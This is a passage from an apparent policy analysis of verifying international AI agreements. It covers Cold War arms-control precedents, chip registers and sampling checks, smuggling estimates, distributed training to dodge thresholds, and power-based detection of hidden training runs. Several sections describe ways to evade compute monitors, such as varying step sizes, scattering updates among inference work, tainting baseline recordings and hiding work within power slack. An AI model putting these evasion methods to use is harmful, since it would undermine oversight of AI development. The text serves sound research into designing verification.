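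These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, although the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Iraq is an extreme case because the main country demanding inspections was also trying to remove the government. The interwar evidence is more convincing because the same governments accepted limits on ships but not on aircraft during the same period of mistrust.

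The missile talks are also the best evidence against Coe and Vaynman's pessimism. The negotiators made the inspections much safer and still detected enough cheating, so the gap between the minimum and the maximum depends partly on how inspections are designed. Engineers are now trying to do the same for chips. Coe and Vaynman suggest other remedies, including a neutral monitor that reports only whether a country is complying, but they note that a rival could infiltrate the monitor, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

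### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans had suggested 20 in 1960.

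The Soviet government apparently thought the Americans had conceded more than they had. In late 1962 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, talked informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, and Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept the "offer". Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten. He recalls in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that Kuznetsov was the one who asked about two or three.

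Daley emphasises that both figures, three and seven, were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that no seismologist had calculated them. Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. American opponents of the ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to cheat this way and what would happen to a country caught trying.

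Better instruments did not settle the argument over inspections. Soviet and American scientists endorsed automatic recording stations in September 1962, but Kennedy's science adviser warned that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes for the stations to replace inspections. Kennedy told Khrushchev that they would need many more than the two or three Khrushchev had mentioned.

In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. The Arms Control Association explains that he was now willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space because this would avoid the issue of inspections. Negotiators initialled a treaty on those terms on 25 July, ten days after the talks opened in Moscow, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Underground testing remained legal and increased, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban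 Treaty*.

A sceptic could argue that the demand for inspections prevented a complete ban, though Khrushchev's July reversal suggests that the two sides were further apart than their proposed numbers of inspections implied, and that they might not have settled on five. The limited treaty was also worth having because it reduced radioactive pollution without requiring either government to admit the other's inspectors. But it channelled testing into the environment where cheating would have been hardest to detect. An AI agreement that covered only large training runs could similarly push developers towards work that is harder to see.

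Politics also affects what governments do about the violations they find. According to another paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The intermediate-range missile treaty gives this some support. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019.

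Politicians choose how much doubt to accept, but evidence limits what they can plausibly say. Daley wants experts to test monitoring methods before negotiating positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave. The testers would disclose their funding, have others repeat their work and report their margins of error. He cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods later adopted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but acknowledges that AI would need much shorter cycles. Negotiators would still have to decide the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, and how reliably and how soon they must detect it. Deciding this early would make it harder for opponents to raise the standard whenever a deal came close.

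### How solving one problem can worsen another

Daley's main claim is that these difficulties feed one another:

1. A country fears that monitors will learn its secrets, so it restricts what they can see.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first country more afraid for its secrets.

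Better AI monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. The software that finds a forbidden training run could also combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when a laboratory will finish its next model. A country also has to consider what future software might extract from the data it hands over today.

Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state, and he expects it to slow the cycle but not stop it.

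Daley shows that the cycle is possible, but the Cold War offers counterexamples. Coe and Vaynman largely credit spy satellites for the success of the first strategic arms talks, which produced agreements in 1972. Similar talks had failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough. The satellites also photographed much that had nothing to do with compliance, yet better spying helped the two countries agree. One reason may be that neither could keep the other's satellites away, so each gave up little by letting them verify a treaty. Monitoring inside data centres requires a country's permission, which makes the cycle more likely there.

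### Restraint without inspectors

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His science advisers considered them slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) credit his announcement with helping to bring about the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans the development and stockpiling of these weapons but provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

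The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

American openness did not prevent this. The United States publicised the destruction of its stocks and let the Soviet health minister visit a converted facility. Bidgood and Revill cite a Russian expert who later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered. Inspections might not have been feasible either, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

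On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines, whether or not Moscow responded. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than in any other period, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

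Neither set of promises came with verification. The main difference was that in 1991 both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons. According to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, a study by the American Joint Staff found nuclear artillery shells expensive, unreliable and largely obsolete. After the attempted coup in Moscow that August, Bush also worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union was running out of money, and one of its officials estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles.

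An earlier pause in nuclear testing fits the same pattern. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union observed a nearly three-year moratorium from 1958, even though they could not agree on how to verify a permanent ban. A Soviet diplomat said Moscow had resumed testing because the Americans were ahead.

| Unverified restraint | What a government could gain by breaking it | Result |
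|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Better weapons during an arms race | Moscow resumed testing |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A weapon the Soviet military wanted and could hide | Moscow cheated in secret |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Little, since both sides wanted the weapons gone | Large reductions, but no treaty |

Three cases cannot prove a rule, and other conditions were favourable in 1991. Relations were good, and Bush arranged a briefing for Gorbachev and telephoned him before the announcement. The two governments had also just finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles under inspection and had just signed START, which also provided for inspections. The withdrawals may therefore have depended on confidence that earlier verification had helped to build.

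In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter write that the initiatives traded durability for speed, because the two governments exchanged no data and could not confirm how many warheads the other had destroyed. Gorbachev proposed a verifiable treaty on tactical nuclear weapons, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one. The Soviet Union soon collapsed, and no treaty limits these weapons today.

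Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided restraint is more likely to succeed once weapons development has levelled off. That is discouraging for limits on the most advanced AI, which is improving quickly and which companies and governments badly want. A promise to slow down would be more like the biological convention or the test moratorium than the withdrawals of 1991. But governments could still promise, without waiting for verification, not to do things they have little wish to do. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did something like this in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

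### A view of everyone's computing

A body that monitored all large-scale computing would know who was training models, where and when. It could leak a company's plans to a competitor, or help a government suppress research it disliked. A complete list of data centres would also help anyone planning to attack them. Coe and Vaynman think a similar concern shaped the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which let inspectors monitor reactors and centrifuge plants closely but gave them no such access to military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Visits could have provided targets for a later bombing campaign.

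Sharing control of the monitoring body can guard against abuse, but it can also protect cheaters. During the test-ban talks, the Americans wanted a single administrator to run a worldwide detection system. Khrushchev objected that this would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". He wanted a three-man body instead, and his negotiators wanted a veto over inspections. A veto would have protected the Soviet Union from a biased administrator, but it would also have let Moscow block the inspection of a secret test.

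Restricting what the monitors collect may make monitoring safer. They could gather only the data needed to enforce a compute threshold and delete it after a fixed time, and the inspected country could audit their records. Daley has such limits in mind when he writes that "trust the inspector" is not a security architecture. People would still have to trust those who design the equipment and judge ambiguous evidence. The danger of monitoring should also be compared with the alternative, in which a few companies and governments control enormous amounts of compute and hardly anyone can see how they use it.

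The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a different objection in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002) quotes her complaint that regulators were making public servants account for themselves in "excessive and sometimes irrelevant detail". According to Psych Safety's *A Question of Trust*, she argued that such systems produce performances of accountability instead of real accountability, and damage the trust they are meant to support. An AI company might likewise put more effort into classifying its projects correctly than into making them safe.

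The presenter of *Taking Issue*, a former inspector, disagreed with O'Neill and praised the culture of accountability. O'Neill herself doubted there was a general crisis of trust, and when BBC Radio 4 interviewed her eight years later, levels of trust had barely changed. This makes it hard to argue that two decades of audits destroyed public trust, although they may still have harmed particular professions.

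Her objection also matters more inside a company than between rival governments, which have little trust to lose. Engineers who now talk freely to outside evaluators might become guarded if every conversation turned into a compliance exercise. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* offers a sensible test: audit should support trustworthiness, and is not worth having if it encourages people to trust the untrustworthy. An auditor who could never publish an unfavourable verdict would fail that test.

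### How much to demand

The arguments against verification are strongest when someone demands certainty. Monitors who tried to rule out every possible violation would need access that no rival would grant, and opponents could always think of another way to cheat. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows the danger of accepting an unverified promise to give up something valuable.

The more a government could gain by breaking a promise, the more verification other governments should demand. Countries can promise to share safety research, or to avoid uses of AI that none of them wants, without waiting for inspectors. If a country could lose its lead by keeping a promise, its rivals will need better evidence that it is doing so. Even then, they could accept a monitoring system that sometimes missed computing clusters too small to change who was ahead, as long as it was likely to find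 a larger one in time for them to respond.

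## Whether all the relevant chips can be found and counted

Monitors who only have to catch large violations still need to know roughly how many chips each side has. That means confirming that declared chips are where their owners say they are and searching for undeclared ones. The search is much harder than checking declared chips, which is mostly careful bookkeeping. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China despite US efforts to keep them out.

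### Checking declared chips

A chip register would list every AI chip above some level of performance, with its serial number, owner and location. Factories would add chips as they made them, and owners would report each sale, move and disposal. As a step toward this, the think tank CNAS (2025) has suggested requiring notice whenever anyone exports a controlled AI chip, re-exports it or transfers its ownership. It thinks the US Commerce Department could do this under its existing powers.

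Inspectors would then compare the register with the chips in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech scheme in which a government reports its chips, foreign inspectors visit the data centres to count them, and security cameras watch for anyone taking them away. Seals could reduce recounting, especially of stored chips. A seal is a numbered tag that breaks if anyone opens the door or crate it is fixed across, so inspectors who find it intact can usually rely on their last count.

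A simple count can expose a large gap between the chips a company has imported and the chips at its sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the count doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so went.

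Serial numbers alone are weak evidence because people can copy them. Gregory Allen, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, told a congressional committee about smugglers who learned of a coming inspection and put duplicated serial numbers on other servers, which his *Written Testimony* credits The Information with discovering. A better check is attestation, in which the chip identifies itself by signing a reply with a secret key stored inside it.

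Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a share s of the registered chips is missing or altered, and inspectors check n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one problem is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If a share s of the chips is missing, each check has a 1 − s chance of landing on a chip that is in order, and the inspectors miss the diversion only if all n checks do. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks will reveal the diversion about 95% of the time, whether the owner has 20,000 chips or 20 million.

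But 1% of 20 million is 200,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. A better approach is to decide how many missing chips would matter and calculate the number of checks from that. The next table uses the earlier figure of 32,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days.

| Registered chips | 32,000 as a share | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
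|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.6% | about 190 |
| 22 million | 0.15% | about 2,060 |
| 200 million | 0.016% | about 18,700 |

At ten minutes each, 18,700 checks would take one person less than two years, so a modest team could do them in a few weeks.

The formula holds only if inspectors choose the chips freely and every check is conclusive. If a check recognised an altered chip only half the time, 300 checks would catch a 1% diversion 78% of the time. If all the missing chips belonged to one of 20 sites and the inspectors visited five, they would have a 25% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they counted at each.

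Some chips will also be missing for innocent reasons. As Rahman notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 failures a day. Not all of these failures would ruin a chip. But the register would need to track repairs and disposals closely, because otherwise an owner could write off working chips as scrap.

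### Looking for undeclared ones

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of detecting secret data centres or forbidden training. It groups them by whether they require nothing from the suspected country, its permission to enter, or rules about how manufacturers design chips.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
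|---|---|---|
| **No permission needed** | | |
| Satellites and other remote sensing | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Small, buried or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers | Work that nobody can see from outside | Projects with few staff or strict secrecy |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | All but large violations |
| Customs data | More imported chips than declared sites need | Chips made at home, and older chips |
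| Financial intelligence | Big purchases of chips and equipment | Purchases through front companies |
| **Access needed** | | |
| Data centre inspections | The number and type of chips on site | Sites the inspectors don't know about |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a country makes | Chips made before inspections began |
| AI developer inspections | Staff accounts, documents and training records | Developers the inspectors don't know about |
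| **Special hardware needed** | | |
| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Older chips, and chips someone has tampered with |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of a chip | The same |

Governments have used methods like the first five for decades. Customs officers and diplomats check what happens to exported American weapons, for example, and economists have compared China's reported economic growth with its electricity use to judge whether it was exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues are less sure about the last two methods, which need more research and have no track record.

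Satellites and power records work best on the biggest sites. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest systems already had more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city. Such systems would be hard to hide. But the year-long covert run described earlier would need only about 10 megawatts, as much as many factories use. Monitors could estimate from a building's power supply how much computing it might be doing, but they would first need a reason to suspect that it contained computers.

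Public information reveals only a minority of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* catalogued more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that they made up 10–20% of total capacity. According to Epoch AI, the dataset included perhaps 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4% of Google's own chips, and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Most of the rest is missing because companies don't announce everything they build, not because they are hiding it. Intelligence agencies also know more than researchers with public data.

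Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, because a secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom could report it. The American financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case, three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. A government running a covert project could stop its staff from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person.

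The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how the chance of a leak depends on the number of staff. If 1,000 people know about a project and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. With 100 people, it is about 10%. The one-in-1,000 figure is made up, and staff who fear their government may all keep quiet for the same reason. Still, a large project is probably much harder to keep secret than a small one.

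### Training spread over thousands of small sites

A government worried about detection by satellite might divide its chips among many ordinary buildings. The chips would then have to exchange data over the internet, which is thousands of times slower than the connections inside a data centre. This used to make large training runs impractical. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before combining results with the other sites, so the sites exchange much less data.

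Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, examines whether such methods would defeat monitoring under a strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman considers a hypothetical rich developer that keeps every site within the registration limit, uses household-speed internet and can train for up to two years.

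Two years is much longer than developers would normally spend on one training run. At today's rate of progress, a run lasting more than about four and a half months loses out to one that starts later with better chips and methods. A treaty that slowed this progress would make long runs worthwhile.

Rahman's simulator starts with the raw computing done at all the sites and multiplies it by penalties for sharing results infrequently, compressing them, and letting copies of the model drift apart. Drift is usually the largest penalty and can waste 10% to 85% of the compute. The simulator then deducts more because small sites have little memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. Rahman based the penalties on published experiments.

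| Target | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Compute that would give an equally good model in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

A limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would therefore be easy to evade if monitors looked only for large sites. Evading a limit of 10^26 FLOP is possible but much harder. It costs more than 100 times as much as reaching 10^25, and the resulting model is only as good as one that an ordinary data centre could train with a fifth of the compute. The same 75,000 chips could finish the training run in about 38 days in one building at 40% efficiency. Spread across several thousand sites, they may need up to two years, and the discovery of any one site during that time could expose the project.

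The bottom row is also the least certain. The largest published run using these methods took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 200 times fewer than the run in that row. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that all the sites finish each round together. Both assumptions favour the cheater, although the efficiency estimates are typically pessimistic. Rahman considers it well established that spread-out training could exceed the thresholds, but does not consider its exact cost at the largest scale well established.

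Rahman doubts that limiting internet speeds or watching traffic would help much, and recommends chip registers, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Registers are particularly useful because spreading a project out wastes compute, so the cheater needs more chips. Rahman would require registration based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, since memory often limits a small site.

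Scher and Thiergart had already recommended tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, partly because a few companies make nearly all the chips, while a data centre could be almost anywhere. A register that started at the factory would work even if nobody could recognise the building where the chips ended up, but it would still depend on keeping track of them after they were sold.

### What smuggling shows

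Smugglers have been diverting chips from the legal trade since the United States began restricting exports to China in October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that they had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, about a third of China's, and comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had.

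Epoch AI reached this estimate by combining two calculations. The first starts with indictments and press reports about chips leaving legal channels, which together involve the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. After allowing for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, it gives a central figure of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each might sell, which gives a central figure of 700,000. Epoch AI gave more weight to the first.

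Nobody knows what proportion of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the reported chips. One is Megaspeed. In the other, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. One more case of that size would raise the known total considerably.

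The estimate is also a poor guide to how many chips China's government could hide under an agreement. Selling these chips is legal in China, so buyers there have had less reason to conceal them from their own government than from American officials. The chips are also scattered among many owners. The government could probably find many of them if it wanted to declare them, but it could also build a secret stockpile from a large supply already in the country that American records couldn't reliably trace.

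A national count can miss chips rented abroad as well as smuggled ones. Current American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries, and Epoch AI leaves those chips out of its estimate. States making an agreement would have to decide which country's allowance they count toward.

### Chips that report their location

Inspectors could also locate a chip by timing its replies. A server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

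This would be accurate enough to tell Singapore from Beijing, but not to identify a building, which may make it more acceptable to countries that want to keep their sites secret. Scher and Thiergart's main concern is that someone might extract the key and use it to respond from somewhere else. A chip can also stop responding, and inspectors would then have to go and look for it. Rahman points out that if thousands stopped responding together, this would itself be a warning.

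Congress is close to requiring some form of location check through the Chip Security Act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The House version also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful effort to remove a similar export measure from the defence bill.

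The Chip Security Act as drafted allows tracking through facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods differ widely in strength, and a company's statement is the weakest unless someone checks it.

The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the magazine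 had also asked Nvidia in October about its Fleet Intelligence software. Software that data centre operators install by choice could help an honest company show where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

Location checks would be most useful for chips made after the checks became compulsory. Scher and Thiergart think a second processor could be added to existing chips, but inspectors would have to find those chips first. Rahman describes a stronger measure, in which each chip needs a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it, so a hidden chip would eventually stop working. But whoever issued the licences could also switch off another country's computers, and a rival may be reluctant to accept that.

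### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimate of a covert project, in a supplement to *Plan A*. The team assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before making a deal with the United States. If the Americans enforce the rules competently, the team estimates that China could collect 0.1% to 1.4% (an 80% range) of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, so this would be 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan, and remains quite uncertain.

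The size of the hidden 1.5% depends on whether it is a share of the world's compute or of China's. Astral Codex Ten describes it as a share of China's. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had about 2 million, so 1.5% would have been 330,000 of the world's or 30,000 of China's. A deal that was safe with 30,000 hidden might not be safe with 330,000.

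The smuggling record suggests that the upper end of *Plan A*'s estimate, 1.4% of the world's compute, may be too low. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute was about twice that, with a range of 1.3% to 7%. The comparison is rough, because those chips crossed the border over several years with far less inspection than *Plan A* calls for. But the plan's estimate relies on enforcement that nobody has yet achieved, and a cautious negotiator would assume that a few per cent could be missing when an agreement began.

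At that scale, no count of chips could guarantee that nobody broke a limit of 10^26 operations. Monitoring could more realistically keep a covert project far smaller than the open ones, which is what *Plan A* relies on. That is less reassuring if a dangerous model turns out to need little compute.

How long a project stays hidden depends on what monitors do after the first count. If they had a 25% chance of finding it each year, the project would have a 42% chance of staying hidden for three years and a 6% chance of staying hidden for ten. With a 10% chance each year, those figures would be 73% and 35%. Fairly weak monitoring would therefore probably catch a project that needed more than a decade to become dangerous, as *Plan A* expects, but it would probably miss one that needed only two or three years.

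A fixed stockpile of smuggled chips matters less as everyone else buys more. The 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025 would be 0.3% of the 200 million in the 2029 scenario. But the stockpile could keep growing too. Newer chips are also more powerful. By listed speed, about 14,000 of Nvidia's B300s match 32,000 H100s, so smugglers can move the same computing power in fewer chips, which leaves fewer for inspectors to find.

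The growth in chip numbers also makes an early register valuable. If the world's stock rises from 22 million to 200 million in three years, at least 89% of the compute in 2029 will come from chips made after 2025. A register that recorded every new chip from the start of that period would cover nearly all of them at the factory, before anyone could hide them. If governments wait until they sign an agreement in 2029, inspectors will have to trace all 200 million through sales records, including any chips smuggled by then.

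## Whether monitors can tell what chips are doing without learning secrets

Counting the chips in a data centre gives only an upper limit on how much training it could do, because the same chips can also run models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The main difference is that during training the chips also exchange adjustments to the model after each batch of data, and an inspector standing beside the racks could not see this exchange. The developer could show which job the chips did by handing over its code, data and model, but these are the secrets it most wants to keep from a rival.

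Measurements taken outside a data centre leave a lot of doubt about what happens inside. A 10-megawatt data centre uses no more electricity than many factories, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, adds that its owner could generate the power on site. Data that chips exchange during training stays on the internal network, and external traffic, such as downloads of training data, is light and easy to disguise. Monitors therefore need instruments on the site's own cables.

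### What power readings show

Power readings are useful to inspectors only if false alarms are rare. Climate simulations and financial models, like AI training, keep chips busy for long periods, and an agreement would not survive many false accusations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy published in April, assessed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, though some figures have appeared since.

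*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) identifies training by a regular rhythm in a data centre's electricity use. In each step of a large training run, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, a cycle that typically repeats about once a second. Chips that serve customers handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use has no steady rhythm. The researchers simulated the electricity use of whole data centres and wrote software that tracks the rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two meter readings a second.

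A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Combining the readings over a whole day reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days.

The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the beat. The best was to vary the amount of work in each step, which kept the chips fully busy and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. But models learn less efficiently this way, and in a small experiment an equally good model needed 93% more compute. A day of monitoring still caught 87% of such runs. Nearly all of the other 13% would have gone undetected however long the monitoring lasted, because they had rhythms at which the method hardly worked. A developer who knew this could choose one of those rhythms, so 87% probably overstates the chance of catching an expert. Nobody has yet tried the method on readings from a real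 data centre.

Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of NVIDIA chip, using readings the chips already report about themselves. But the developer controls the hardware that produces these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. Inspectors would own this sensor. Both methods did much worse against a disguise in which the developer trains a small add-on to a model and scatters the updates among ordinary inference.

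In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current while an H200 did its declared work, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different. This method doesn't require teaching software what training looks like. It caught all 188 bouts of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, only half an hour of that time was inference, and the model was tiny.

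| Test | What the sensor measured | Result on ordinary training | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026 | Chips' built-in readings | 98.2% accuracy | Down to 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026 | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October 2026 | Simulated power use of a whole site | At least 96% detected | Down to 27% in five minutes, or 87% in a day |
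| Kimpson, November 2026 | Current into one chip | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9%, but without the add-on disguise |

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good rate for one chip, but at a site with 100,000 chips it would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but nobody has tested this.

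Kimpson's method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level completely hid the best-disguised run, and inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. To guard against this, they would need to watch the recording sessions and occasionally run some training themselves to check that the alarm still worked.

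### How much work a power meter could miss

To enforce a limit on operations, inspectors need to know how many operations the chips performed, as well as what kind of work they did. Every operation uses energy, so the electricity the chips used sets a maximum on how many they could have performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that maximum is, using measurements from NVIDIA's older A100 chip. Even in a single 16-bit format, the energy used per operation varied from 1.1 to 2.2 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A developer could run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the electricity it saved for hidden work.

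The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case for the inspectors, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, leaving 58%. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, the room for it is

0.58 × 2 = 1.16

times what the chip could do in the declared format if it did nothing else. This is an upper bound, and a real schedule might not reach it, but the researchers found one that could hide at least 0.41.

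If inspectors can also rerun the declared work and restrict how the developer operates its chips, the bound falls to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that would still allow 10^26 hidden operations in about 200 days. A power meter is therefore useful for deciding which sites to examine more closely, but poorly suited to enforcing a precise limit.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

Repeating part of a developer's computation gives much stronger evidence of what its chips did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could do this without seeing the developer's secrets. The scheme is for catching training runs at least as large as the one that produced Chinchilla, a language model.

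A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the numbers that make up the model. Those numbers depend on everything that has happened in the run so far, which makes them a good fingerprint of it. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip takes a snapshot of its slice and saves it to the developer's storage. The chip records a hash of the snapshot, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if any digit of the slice changed.
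2. The developer keeps a training record containing its settings, its data in order of use, and snapshots of the whole model at regular intervals. It gives inspectors hashes of the record, which commit it to the contents without revealing them.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read their hashes. The developer has to match each hash to a training record.
4. Inspectors choose random segments of the record. On a cluster of computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world, the developer loads the snapshot from the start of each segment and the cluster repeats the training up to the next one.
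5. The cluster compares its result with the snapshot in the record. It also checks whether the run followed the rules, for example on total operations or types of data. Inspectors see only the verdict.

The two results will rarely match exactly. Small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic build up, so even two honest repetitions gradually drift apart. The cluster therefore accepts a segment if

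distance between the recorded and repeated snapshots < ε,

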